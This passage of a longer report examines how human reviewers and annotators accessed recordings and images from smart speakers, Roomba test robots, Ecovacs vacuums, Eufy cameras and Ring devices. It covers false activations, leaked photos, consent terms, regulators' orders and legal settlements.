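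The figure of 0.2% also gives a misleading impression of how likely a household was to have a listener. The household in the example above makes about eleven recordings a day at the medium threshold, or 4,100 a year. If Google picked 0.2% of them at random, reviewers would hear about eight. The chance that at least one of those was a false activation is:

1 − 0.998^657 ≈ 73%

Here 657 is the number of false activations in a year. A household that used its speaker less or watched less television would face a lower risk. But reviewers could hear something private from a large share of homes even if they listened to only a small share of all recordings.

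### What Siri's contractors heard

About two weeks after VRT's story, the Guardian published an account by a contractor who worked on Siri. Contractors regularly overheard medical appointments, drug deals and couples having sex, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Apple called the work "grading". Contractors had to decide, among other things, whether the user had said "Hey Siri" or something else had set off the recording, so they inevitably heard false activations. Naked Security, a blog from the security company Sophos, noted that accidental clips were the main source of sensitive material in the Guardian's account.

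Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) reported that Apple's contractors heard less than 1% of each day's Siri activations, often for only a few seconds, but that some clips came with the user's location, contacts and app data. Apple later put the share at less than 0.2%, which is consistent with the earlier figure because both are upper limits.

Apple had stressed that it stored Siri recordings under a random identifier instead of the user's name and removed the identifier after six months. The data attached to the recordings undermined this protection, because a clip that mentions a doctor, together with a location and a contact's name, may be enough for a listener to work out who is speaking.

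### How Apple and Google changed their review programmes

Apple suspended Siri grading worldwide at the beginning of August 2019. At the end of the month it apologised and announced new rules in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019). By default, it would no longer keep audio of what people said to Siri, though users could opt in to having their audio used and opt out later. Only Apple employees, not outside contractors, would listen to the audio, and they would try to delete any accidental recordings.

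Apple's promise to delete accidental recordings doesn't always keep those conversations private. If an employee has to listen to a recording to find out that it was an accident, deleting it afterwards only prevents further use. Even if only employees do the work, strangers still hear users' recordings, though Apple can supervise its own staff more closely than a vendor's.

Google had paused human transcription worldwide too. In September 2019, it apologised in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* for not making its use of recordings clear enough. Google said it did not store audio by default, and that reviewers would hear clips only from people who had turned on the Voice & Audio Activity setting. The setting would now mention human reviewers, and existing users had to confirm their choice before reviewers could hear their clips. Many of them had presumably turned the setting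 on without knowing that people would listen.

Google kept the language experts but promised to add privacy filters to the process, delete most audio older than a few months and improve its detection of accidental recordings. It said the Assistant already deleted audio as soon as the software recognised that it had started by mistake. The software had presumably failed to recognise this for VRT's 153 clips.

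Google also announced a control for the sensitivity of the wake word. This lets a household choose a row in the table above, accepting more ignored requests to get fewer false activations, or the reverse, because only a better detector can reduce both.

From September 2019, Amazon let customers set their recordings to be deleted automatically after three or 18 months, but it still kept them indefinitely by default. The US government described this arrangement four years later in its case about children's recordings.

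### Hamburg's order against Google

Within weeks of the leak, Hamburg's data protection authority opened a case against Google and barred the company's employees and contractors from reviewing Assistant recordings for three months, the longest period the procedure allowed. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reported that the ban began on 1 August 2019.

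The authority relied on the urgency provision, Article 66, of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. This seems to have been the first use of that power, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*. Google said it had already told the authority on 26 July that it had stopped the reviews. The ban may therefore have changed little from day to day, but it prevented Google from resuming them at will.

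In its annual report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (2020), the authority set two conditions for starting again. Users had to agree actively to the storage of their audio, and Google had to warn them about false activations and recordings they might not notice. The setting Google announced in September met the first condition. It is unclear whether the notice for that setting also gave the required warning, because Google's announcement discussed accidental recordings but described the notice as concerning human reviewers.

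Neither condition solves a problem that the authority itself raised. A speaker picks up everyone in the room, including relatives, flatmates and visitors, but only the person who set it up sees the consent screen. False activations make this worse, because a visitor who never uses the speaker would be heard at most in the background of a deliberate request, but can easily set the speaker off by accident.

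### The US case on children's Alexa recordings

In May 2023, the US government sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely unless a parent deleted them. US law allows a company to keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for.

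Amazon said it kept the recordings to answer the child's request, let parents listen to old recordings and improve Alexa. The government replied that a request takes a few seconds to answer, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping the recordings for ever. It also pointed out that children's recordings were valuable to Amazon as training data, because children speak differently from adults.

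Until mid-2019, when a customer deleted a recording, Amazon removed the audio but kept the written transcript and continued using it to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the customer's screen along with the play button, which suggested that Amazon had deleted both the text and the audio. Amazon also kept location data from the Alexa app that users had asked it to delete. It first discovered this in February 2018 and was still finding such errors in early 2022.

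According to the complaint, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019. About 15,000 of them had no business need for it, and many did not work on Alexa products. Amazon's own rules forbade such wide access. There is no suggestion that all of these employees played customers' recordings, but an outsider could learn little about exposure by counting reviewers, because so many other employees were also able to listen.

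Amazon settled with the FTC for $25 million. It disputed the claims and denied breaking the law, The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine* reported. The settlement covered only Alexa, and the FTC reached a separate settlement over Ring's home cameras at the same time.

Amazon must delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. It must honour deletion requests and may not mislead customers about who has access to their voice data. The FTC explains that Amazon also may not use voice data to create or improve any product after a customer has asked it to delete that data. This closes the gap that had let Amazon keep using transcripts. The terms cover storage, deletion and honesty, but Amazon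 may still have people review recordings it is entitled to keep.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

American customers sued Apple and Google over false activations. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle. The settlement covers people in the United States who owned a device with Siri and whose private conversations Apple obtained, or shared with others, because of an unintended activation. It covers the period from September 2014 to the end of 2024, according to the amended approval order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, September 2025).

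The settlement period extends five years past Apple's 2019 reforms, reflecting that false activations were still a legal risk after Apple stopped keeping audio by default. The longer period does not show that reviewers kept hearing accidental recordings in those years, because a defendant usually wants a settlement to cover as many possible claims as it can.

Claimants had expected up to $20 per device but received about $8.02, for at most five devices ($40.10), according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. Payments began on 23 January 2026. iDrop News estimates that roughly two thirds of the $95 million reached claimants, which would mean they claimed for nearly eight million devices. Apple also agreed to delete recordings of individual users from before October 2019, according to OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*.

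Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit, while denying wrongdoing. Customers had accused it of recording them after false activations and using the conversations to choose advertisements, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The court gave preliminary approval in March, and Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) reported that the case was said to involve the conversations of millions of people.

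The advertising claim goes well beyond what the reviewers disclosed in 2019, and the settlement leaves it unproven. Hamburg's authority had looked into similar complaints about phones. It set up a laboratory in early 2019, recreated suspected cases and checked a list of apps for signs that they were sending audio. By the end of that year it had found no cases of unauthorised microphone use. This is only modest evidence in Google's favour, because the authority said voice assistants are closed systems and harder to inspect than ordinary apps.

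The court gave final approval to Google's $68 million Assistant privacy settlement in October 2026. Lawyers received $22.7 million, and 1.49 million claimants share the rest in payments of $2 to $56 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). The average payment is about $30 before administrative costs.

Apple, Google and Amazon all settled, so no court in these cases ruled on whether a company may let people listen to recordings its device made by mistake. The settlements were also small for companies of this size. Apple's $95 million equaled about nine hours of its 2024 profit, while the customers' lawyers had estimated that a trial could cost it $1.5 billion, according to OpenClassActions.

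### Whether opt-in review has lasted

In *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), published eight days after the end of the period covered by the settlement, Apple says it still keeps no audio of Siri interactions unless users explicitly opt in to help improve Siri, and that it uses those recordings only for that purpose. The statement does not repeat Apple's 2019 promise that only its employees will listen to the recordings. The omission does not prove that the policy has changed, but it is relevant to customers deciding whether to opt in.

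Moving speech recognition onto the device may protect people more than the opt-in does, since reviewers cannot hear audio that never reaches the company. Apple says that capable devices now process the audio of requests entirely on the device, unless the user chooses to share it. But it lists only iPhones with an A12 chip or later, in certain languages, and not the HomePod, its home speaker.

Some Siri requests still need a larger model on a server. For requests that use Apple Intelligence, Apple runs that model on a system called Private Cloud Compute, which it says does not store users' data or let Apple see it. If the system works as described, it leaves no recording for anyone to review.

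Google's opt-in was stricter than Apple's in one respect, because it made existing users confirm a choice they had already made. Unlike Apple and Google, Amazon still saved Alexa recordings and transcripts of adults and children forever by default in May 2023, nearly four years after the disclosures. Customers who didn't want this had to change the setting or delete the recordings themselves.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies keep these promises, because a speaker would behave the same way whether or not its maker followed the opt-in policy. Customers learned about the reviewers in 2019 because workers told journalists, not because privacy policies made it clear. Customers also could not see that Amazon kept transcripts after deleting the audio. The news site CNET reported this in May 2019, and Amazon confirmed it that summer in a letter to a US senator.

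The opt-in covers less than many users probably assume, because it applies to audio and not necessarily to text. When Apple stopped keeping audio by default in 2019, it said it would continue to use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri. It kept these transcripts for up to six months, even for people who had not opted in, according to iClarified's *Apple Posts New Support Document on Siri Privacy and Grading* (2019). A transcript omits the speaker's voice and anything the software fails to recognise, but it can still contain the sensitive part of a recording, such as somebody's description of a medical problem captured by a false activation.

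## Images from Roomba test robots that labelling workers posted online

In the fall of 2020, annotators in Venezuela posted photographs of people's homes in online groups where they talked about their work. Development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 had taken the photographs on purpose, whereas smart speakers record private moments mostly by accident. MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the pictures as screenshots in 2022 and traced how they got from people's homes to social media.

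### From a test home to Facebook

The pictures came from homes in countries including France, Germany, Spain, the United States and Japan, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). The robots sent them to iRobot's servers, and iRobot shared them with Scale AI, a San Francisco annotation vendor. Contract workers in Venezuela received them for labelling, and some posted screenshots in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord.

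The blog IMAO (2022) reposted the opening of the magazine's investigation, which describes the pictures. One is a screenshot of a young woman sitting on a toilet with her shorts down to mid-thigh. It has a large picture above a strip of smaller video stills. Her face is blocked in the large picture, perhaps to protect her, but visible in the stills. Another picture shows a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor and watching the robot, apparently amused. His face is clearly visible.

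The other pictures show rooms, some with people in them and one with a dog. Boxes surround the furniture and other objects, with labels such as "tv", "plant_or_flower" and "ceiling_light". A robot vacuum can't run into a ceiling light, so iRobot probably wanted these pictures for more than avoiding obstacles. Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, wrote in the company's *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development* that training data also helps its robots identify rooms. Training a robot to recognise bathrooms requires pictures of them, but those pictures don't need to show anyone using the room.

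iRobot confirmed that its devices had taken the 15 pictures, and PetaPixel reported that they were among the two million or so images it had shared with Scale AI.

The 15 pictures are only the ones that reached the magazine, so their share of the two million, about one in 133,000, is a poor guide to how often workers shared what they saw. The magazine's reporters concluded from interviews with annotators and researchers that other pictures had probably ended up online.

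### Why the workers posted them

Eileen Guo, who led the investigation, told Marketplace that the workers wanted help with strange shapes in the images and were not trying to violate anyone's privacy. The homes were furnished very differently from those they knew in Venezuela. The workers had set up the groups themselves and also used them to exchange advice about payments.

This explanation is plausible because crowdwork annotators who work alone at home have no colleagues nearby to ask, and they lose money if the client rejects their work. Posting a screenshot in a group of fellow annotators is a quick way to identify an unfamiliar object. Amazon's Alexa reviewers also asked one another for help, but in internal chat rooms. The Venezuelan workers used Facebook and Discord, where neither iRobot nor Scale AI could delete a picture or see who had saved it.

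The picture of the woman on the toilet fits this explanation less well. It carried a note for the annotators, which Guo recalled as "Don't tag this image, it's only here for your context," so the worker would not have needed help labelling it. The worker may have had a question about another frame in the same video or shared the picture because it was shocking. The published accounts do not show which.

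Context pictures show annotators the neighbouring frames, which reduces mistakes because an object that is hard to recognise in one frame may be obvious a second later, when the robot has moved. But annotators also see more of a household than they label. Although the note kept the woman out of the labelled data, annotators could still see her picture.

The note also raises a question about iRobot's account of its precautions. According to AdGuard, the company said it removed pictures of people who were naked or otherwise compromised before it shared the data, but did not explain why this one remained. A filter can miss a picture, but somebody had prepared an instruction for the annotators who would see this one. The instruction may have been standard text that software attached to every unlabelled frame, in which case perhaps nobody at iRobot or Scale AI had looked at the picture first.

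### What the testers signed

iRobot told MIT Technology Review that it had a consent agreement for every one of the 15 pictures. It declined to show them, citing legal reasons. After the first article appeared, test users sent the magazine copies of what they had signed, including agreements on nondisclosure, product loans and some of the individual tests.

Most of the privacy terms were in the "global test agreement for development robots", a document of roughly 1,300 words. Half a dozen people who signed it between 2019 and 2022 independently supplied similar versions. In the 2019 text, iRobot named itself as the controller, which under European law is the party that decides why and how to use personal data. iRobot also promised to vet its outside vendors for privacy and security, hold them to strict confidentiality and sign a data processing agreement with them.

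The testers agreed that iRobot could use their text, video, images and audio for many purposes, such as diagnosing faults, market research, trade presentations and "internal training, including machine learning and object detection".

None of the agreements that the magazine saw explicitly mentioned that other people would look at and analyse the pictures. A careful reader could have inferred this from two clauses, in which iRobot reserved the right to train software on the pictures and to let vendors process them, but only if the reader knew that people label training data by hand. The word "internal" also suggests that the pictures stay inside the company.

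The agreement required testers outside the United States to accept that iRobot might process their data in countries with weaker legal protection, but it had no corresponding passage for testers in the United States. Several U.S. testers later objected to the transfer of their data abroad, and one wrote to the magazine that they had had no idea it was going overseas.

iRobot said that it also encouraged testers to "remove anything they deem sensitive" from the robot's path, including children. This is easy advice to follow for a letter on the floor, but much harder for a child who lives in the house. Testers ran the robots several times a week for weeks, and the robots drove from room to room by themselves. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, pointed out that nobody can control where everyone in a home is at all times. The advice also worked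 against the reason for testing in occupied homes, which is to record rooms as people normally leave them. And it relied on one person to speak for everybody in the home.

James Baussmann, iRobot's spokesman, replied that the clause on machine learning covered many kinds of test, and that a tester might, for example, send in a video of a robot stuck on an object. He said the agreement for each test that collected pictures for annotation contained specific terms. He also said iRobot could not be sure that the people who had come forward had taken part in the work behind the leaked pictures.

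Baussmann's reply could be correct. The magazine had only some of the agreements for individual tests, and the one that covered the 15 pictures may have been clearer. iRobot could have settled the question by publishing that agreement with the names removed. Until it does, the best evidence is the documents that testers supplied. These support the claim that testers agreed to recording and machine learning, but not that they agreed to let contract workers abroad view the pictures.

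### What the testers had understood

Nearly a dozen people who took part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 contacted MIT Technology Review after the first article. Their shock was mostly about what happened to the recordings after iRobot collected them, including how many people were involved.

Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products over a decade, received a preproduction J series robot in December 2019. He was surprised by how much of the recordings people reviewed, because he had assumed that software did about 80% of the work and people dealt with the exceptions. That division of work is closer to how a labelling system like SAM 3's works today than to how annotators labelled pictures in 2020.

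Another tester had expected people to look at the video only if something went wrong. A third had skimmed the terms and missed the part about sharing video and images with a third party, which "would've given me pause". A tester whom the magazine calls B had taken the agreement for standard boilerplate and admitted that he just wanted a free product. He had expected somebody within a company to view and tag his pictures. He was angry that iRobot had made testers promise secrecy about the product and then chosen to "basically subcontract their most intimate work to the lowest bidder".

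Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had handled the disclosure responsibly, citing the agreement and a prominent sticker on the robot. He had understood that the robot would take video inside his home and that somebody would tag it. He added that he was not an average internet user. He still objected that iRobot's storage and controls had allowed a contractor to export the data.

These accounts cannot show what share of testers felt misled. People who were content had less reason to write to a journalist, and some who wrote had not read the agreement closely. But people who volunteer to test gadgets tend to know more about technology than the average customer. If several of them did not realise how much of the labelling people did by hand, a typical household would probably have understood less.

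The testers received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for running the robot several times a week over several weeks, and they had to return it. B got $30 for three months of daily data collection, or about 33 cents a day. At the low-end price of $0.036 per box, $30 would have paid for about 830 boxes, enough to label about 80 pictures with ten objects each. iRobot may have paid less for the household's recordings than it would cost to label a small part of them, although it also had to supply the robot.

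Baussmann said that payment varied with the work, and that iRobot had not recruited all its paid data collectors through Betabound, the volunteer testing site. Some of those recruited elsewhere may have earned more. Betabound tells volunteers that it does not pay them because companies could not expect honest feedback from paid testers. That reason makes sense for opinions about a product, but it is a weaker reason for paying little when the company also wants pictures from inside the home.

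### How iRobot and Scale AI answered

iRobot's main defence was that the pictures did not come from customers. Angle wrote that they came from the specially modified robots that paid data collectors and employees had used in 2020. Nothing in the published material contradicts this. Guo said she had begun the investigation worried that iRobot was training on customers' data, and was somewhat relieved to learn that it was not.

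Angle worded his assurance about training data narrowly, writing that "currently" none of the data in active use for training came from customers. In the same post, he said that J7 owners could already choose to submit pictures, which iRobot would use for training in the future. The distinction between testers and customers also makes little difference to a person in a leaked photograph. At least one of the testers later bought a Roomba, and Centercode, the company behind Betabound, promotes testing as a way to win customers.

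iRobot also relied on consent. Angle wrote that participants "are informed and acknowledge how the data will be collected". Fortune (2023) reported the company's position as a broader one, that it had made participants aware of how it would use the data. The agreements back up Angle's wording well enough. They are much weaker support for the version in Fortune, because they left out the human labelling.

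Each test robot had a neon green sticker that read "video recording in progress". Igor's account confirms that the sticker was there and easy to see. It would also have warned visitors who had signed nothing, which a smart speaker's consent screen cannot do. But the sticker didn't state who would watch the recordings, and the people in the pictures could hardly avoid a machine that drove up to them.

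iRobot also cited the automatic deletion of images of people on its retail robots. That feature belongs to a different product from the one that took the pictures, and it protects only people whom the software detects. It does raise the question of why iRobot did not run the same kind of detector on the test pictures before sending them to Scale AI. In 2020 the detector may not have been ready, and iRobot would have needed pictures of people to train it. It could have obtained those from adults who had agreed to pose for them.

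According to PetaPixel, Scale AI and iRobot both acknowledged that posting the pictures violated the agreements between the companies. Scale AI added that the workers had also breached their agreements with it. So the promised confidentiality clauses seem to have covered both iRobot's dealings with Scale AI and Scale AI's dealings with the workers. The clauses gave the companies grounds to act against a worker after a leak but could not stop someone from taking a screenshot.

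Angle attributed the leak to "an image annotation service provider" and said iRobot was ending the relationship. According to MIT Technology Review, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures in the fall of 2022. The workers had posted them about two years earlier, and there is no sign that iRobot knew of the leak before the magazine asked. After ending the contract, iRobot still depended on other vendors that could have the same problem. Angle also promised measures to prevent a similar leak by any provider, but Guo told Marketplace that iRobot had not answered questions about what those measures were.

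Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a manufacturer acting as data controller cannot hand all responsibility for the robot's effect on privacy to the employees and volunteers who take it home. The testers had no control over which vendor or pictures iRobot chose. In his post, Angle expressed deep regret that the pictures had leaked, but gave no indication that letting annotators see people's faces had been a mistake.

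Accounts also differ on whom iRobot warned. Angle wrote that the company had alerted "the employee and other data collector" affected, which sounds like two people. Guo spoke of 15 individuals, but may have meant the 15 pictures, since some of them show no person. The two people Angle mentioned may correspond to the pictures of the boy and the woman, which he singled out in the same paragraph. But the 15 pictures came from at least five countries, and therefore from at least five homes. If iRobot notified only two people, it left out some of the households whose rooms had appeared online.

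iRobot did not say whether it would tell its other test users. Those who contacted the magazine had received no notice. Greg compared this with a shop that loses card details and warns all its customers, not only the one whose card a thief has used. The comparison is reasonable because neither iRobot nor the testers could know which of the two million pictures other workers had saved. Data collection itself carried on. The month the investigation appeared, iRobot began a new test on Betabound that specifically recruited people in Germany.

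### iRobot's bankruptcy and its household data

Amazon was trying to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion when the pictures became public. Antitrust concerns ended the deal, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Demaitre (2026), in *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*, attributes the company's difficulties to falling revenue, trouble diversifying and the failed sale, and does not mention the leak.

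The buyer was Picea, a Chinese company that already manufactured most of iRobot's products and had lent it money. Picea acquired all of iRobot's shares on 23 January 2026. iRobot (2026) announced that it had created an American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect US consumers' data and keep it apart from the foreign owner. The subsidiary is to have an independent board of US citizens and its own data security officer. According to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*, Robert McCarthy, one of the five directors on iRobot's new board, also sits on the subsidiary's board. This overlap makes the separation less complete than it would be with no shared directors, though it does not prove that Picea can reach the data.

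Helen Greiner, one of iRobot's founders, had found it "bizarre" that there was no public outcry about the data passing to a Chinese company. Gary Cohen, the chief executive, rejected the concern in TechRadar's *'Your data is not going to leave the US'*, saying the data was encrypted on Amazon servers in the United States and would stay there. iRobot added that the reorganisation had not changed how it collected, stored or used personal information.

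Cohen's assurance is hard to reconcile with iRobot's privacy policy. In the pre-sale version, iRobot (2024) told customers that some of its service providers operated outside the place where it collected their data, and that the data could be stored or processed there. If this has not changed, some data may still leave the country. Server location also offers limited protection. The 15 pictures were on iRobot's servers too, yet annotators in Venezuela could view and copy them. To know who may see a picture, a customer needs to know which vendors have access and from where.

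The policy also allowed iRobot to share personal information with a buyer and to give other companies with the same owner access to it. iRobot Safe is meant to limit this for American customers. For people elsewhere, iRobot refers more vaguely to "other controls".

Customers can still contribute pictures through an app setting called Obstacle Image Review, which lets them look at images of obstacles and tell the robot how to behave next time. According to iRobot, the robot continues to avoid obstacles if an owner turns the setting off. Owners therefore have a better choice than the testers had, because refusing does not disable the product's main function. iRobot's newer robots still carry cameras. Davis (2026), in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*, reported that the most expensive of the models launched in the United States in July uses them to avoid obstacles.

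The sale's effect on the pictures from test homes is less clear. iRobot's announcement describes protections for "consumer data", and the company had insisted in 2022 that its testers were not consumers. The announcement does not mention test recordings, so people who tested a Roomba cannot tell from it whether iRobot still holds their pictures or whether iRobot Safe protects them.

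## Recordings from customers' own devices at Ecovacs, Eufy and Ring

Ecovacs, Eufy and Ring have all sought training data from products that people had already bought, whereas the leaked Roomba pictures came from test robots. Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, invites customers to join a data programme. Eufy, the security-camera brand of the Chinese company Anker, offered to pay owners for particular clips. Ring, an American maker of video doorbells and home cameras that Amazon bought in 2018, let workers in Ukraine label customers' videos without properly asking for their consent.

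### Ecovacs' product improvement programme

In October 2024, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported that Ecovacs was training AI models on photos, videos and voice recordings from inside customers' homes. Ecovacs replied that these customers were "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

Ecovacs customers may not have known much about this data collection. Schneier (2024), in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, points out that the details were in a privacy policy elsewhere in the app, so customers had to look for them. The policy let Ecovacs collect three kinds of data for research: the robot's map of the home, voice recordings from its microphone, and photos or videos from its camera. Ecovacs could also keep and use recordings and pictures that the customer had deleted in the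 app.

Ecovacs had once made a firmer promise about deletion. In a 2020 help page for one of its robots, *When T8 AIVI is patrolling at home, where are the photos captured*, it told owners that pictures they deleted in the app would also disappear from its server. Both statements could be true if Ecovacs copies some pictures into a separate training collection and owners delete only the copy shown in the app, though few owners would expect that.

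Two Ecovacs engineers said in 2020 that the company needed its own pictures because they could find no suitable public dataset. A vacuum's camera views rooms from floor level and captures unusual objects. Ecovacs first collected data with institutions around the world and, once the robots were on sale, added data from customers who had joined the programme. A reader quoted this passage of the ABC's report in a comment under Schneier's post, along with the company's assurance that the robot anonymises user information before uploading anything.

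A robot can easily leave out the owner's name, but the recording itself may still identify people. Google had replaced names with serial numbers, and VRT's reporters still found several of the people in its Assistant clips. Voices are hard to disguise without spoiling the recording for speech recognition. For pictures, Ecovacs relies on software that blurs any area in which it detects a human body, according to CHOICE. If such software detected 95% of people, a thousand photos with one person in each would still show 50 people unblurred. The 95% rate is an assumption, but it is within the range that SAM 3 reached in the IndoorCrowd tests. Those tests didn't require SAM 3 to recognise people from their ankles alone, as a robot's software may have to.

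CHOICE also describes a second route, in which the robot photographs an object it can't identify and asks the owner for permission to share the photo. If Ecovacs' AI can't identify the object either, employees of the company's affiliates in China look at the photo. This is a better form of consent, because the owner decides about one photo rather than everything the robot may record in future. But the employees see only photos that the software couldn't interpret, and these could include people the blurring also misses, such as someone lying half under a blanket.

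CHOICE mentions employees of affiliates but no outside contractors, so Ecovacs may depend less on annotation vendors than iRobot did. This account covers only photos of unidentified objects, so it doesn't show who labels the recordings from the improvement programme.

Customers can leave the programme in the robot's settings or the app's privacy settings, according to Ecovacs' *Can Robot Vacuum Cameras Be Hacked?* What happens to recordings that Ecovacs already has is less clear. Under Ecovacs' *Privacy policy* (2025), which covers its European website, customers have a right to have their personal data erased, and Ecovacs promises to "delete or anonymise" the data when a customer closes an account. If Ecovacs regards the programme's photos as already anonymous, it may conclude that it has nothing to erase. The policy refers owners to the app's separate privacy policy for what the robots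 record.

Ecovacs sets a clearer limit on how long it keeps the details people submit when they apply to test unreleased products. Under its *New Product Testing Program and Privacy Protection Statement*, it deletes them one year after the recruitment round ends.

### What other makers of camera vacuums promise

Roborock, another Chinese manufacturer, claims to train its obstacle recognition without customers' pictures. According to its *Trust Center* (2026), the training data come only from a "simulated home environment", which could mean computer-generated rooms or furnished rooms in a laboratory. Roborock trained its voice model on recordings made in its own labs. The robot encrypts the obstacle photos it stores, and when the owner opens one in the app, the photo passes through Roborock's cloud but isn't kept there.

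Roborock's *User Experience Improvement Program* is much narrower. It covers software versions, clicks in the app, cleaning habits, settings and crash logs, but no images. Xiaomi's *Mi Robot Vacuum and Privacy* describes a similar approach. Obstacle avoidance runs entirely on the robot, and the company collects app usage data only from customers who have agreed.

These promises suggest that a maker can sell a camera vacuum without collecting pictures from customers' homes. Such pictures may still be useful, since staged and simulated homes miss many rare objects. Roborock's robots may recognise fewer rare objects than Ecovacs' do, or the difference may be too small for customers to notice. Outsiders also can't verify where Roborock's training data come from. The company displays a certificate under EN 303 645, a European security standard for connected devices, but the certificate doesn't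 show whose pictures it used to train its robots.

### Eufy's payments for videos of thefts

To train its cameras to recognise thieves, Eufy offered owners $2 for each video of somebody stealing a parcel or trying to open a car door, and aimed to collect 20,000 of each, according to PetaPixel's *Anker Paid Eufy Camera Users $2 Per Video to Train AI* (2025). Jacobs reported in *Anker paid Eufy owners $2 per video to train its AI* that the campaign ran from 18 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Owners could earn at most $40 per camera.

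Eufy asked camera owners for videos of both real and staged thefts "to ensure we have enough data", according to *Anker offered to pay Eufy camera owners to share videos for training* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025). Android Authority's *Not enough package thieves to train your AI?* (2025) reports that owners who had not recorded enough real thefts could film themselves pretending to be thieves.

A rough calculation shows why Eufy could not simply wait for thieves. Suppose that a typical camera records one parcel theft every ten years. During the ten weeks of the campaign, it would record:

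0.1 × 70 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.019 thefts

To get 20,000 clips of real thefts, Eufy would need every theft recorded by about a million cameras. If only one in twenty owners who recorded a theft sent in the clip for $2, it would need 21 million cameras. If owners staged thefts, a thousand of them could supply the same number by sending in 20 clips each. The theft rate used here is invented, and owners may have had older footage, but staging would still require far fewer owners even if thefts were ten times as common.

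The whole collection would have cost Eufy $80,000 at most, and that price included some of the annotation. An owner who submits a clip as a parcel theft has already found the right few seconds of footage and supplied the most important label. Annotators may still have to mark the person and the parcel, but they don't have to search thousands of hours of footage to find them.

Staged clips have a weakness specific to theft, because a camera can't see who owns a parcel. The supposed thief is usually the owner picking up their own parcel, which the software must otherwise learn to ignore. The model therefore has to rely on behaviour such as hurrying or glancing round, which it learns from people's ideas of how thieves act, while real thieves may walk up calmly in a delivery company's jacket.

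Clips from the same doorstep are also much alike. The formula for the effective number of pictures, given earlier for homes, applies here too. If a thousand owners each send 20 clips, and two clips from the same owner are half alike (ρ = 0.5), the 20,000 clips are worth about as much as 1,900 independent ones:

1,000 × 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1,900

This may be why Eufy limited the payment per camera, though the limit also discouraged people from treating the offer as a job. The clips still had an advantage over footage Eufy could have staged at its offices, because they came from real doorsteps with their own lighting, steps and hedges.

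Eufy's method compares well on privacy with the others in this section, because the owner chose each clip, knew it was for AI training and could check who was in it. Everyone in a staged clip can agree to appear, but a real clip shows a stranger whom the owner accuses of a crime and who has no say in whether it is shared. Jacobs also found that Anker had told owners little about how it would use or store the clips.

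### Ring's annotators in Ukraine

Ring's early software had trouble telling a visitor from a passing car or a falling leaf, and customers complained about false alerts. To improve the software, Ring employed "data operators" in Ukraine who marked the moving objects in videos from its cameras. The Intercept (2019) reported that, beginning in 2016, Ring gave its Ukrainian research team access to a cloud folder with every video from every Ring camera in the world. The team also received a database that linked each video to a customer.

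A few thousand varied clips would have been a good start for a model that recognises people, and annotators did not need a customer's identity to draw a box round a dog. Sharing the folder was simply the easiest way to hand over the data. The Information, which had published the first report a month earlier, wrote that Ring was running through its cash while its founder, Jamie Siminoff, was eager to show investors and possible buyers progress in AI. Mitura, a Ring employee, told colleagues that the team in Kyiv consisted largely of inexperienced engineers with no training in handling sensitive information.

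A source with direct knowledge of the labelling told The Intercept that annotators watched footage from inside homes as well as from doorbells. They sometimes showed each other the videos they were working on and described seeing people kissing, firing guns and stealing.

Ring replied that it annotated only videos that customers had shared publicly in its Neighbors app and videos from a small fraction of users who had given explicit written consent. The reply, written in the present tense, fits the rules Ring adopted in early 2018 but doesn't address the reports about 2016 and 2017.

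### What the FTC found

The FTC sued Ring in May 2023, and the agency's account of those earlier years largely agrees with the journalists'. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Until July 2017, they could also download and share them freely. Ring had sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016, and customers often put them in bedrooms and nurseries. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

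The worst case the FTC describes involved a Ring employee, not an annotator in Ukraine. Over three months in 2017, he watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". Such abuse can look like ordinary work at a company where staff routinely watch customers' videos. When a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first said it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

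Ring restricted access in stages:

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | Ring introduced its first restrictions on downloading, saving and transferring videos |
| September 2017 | Customer service agents needed the customer's consent, but hundreds of other employees and contractors kept access to everything |
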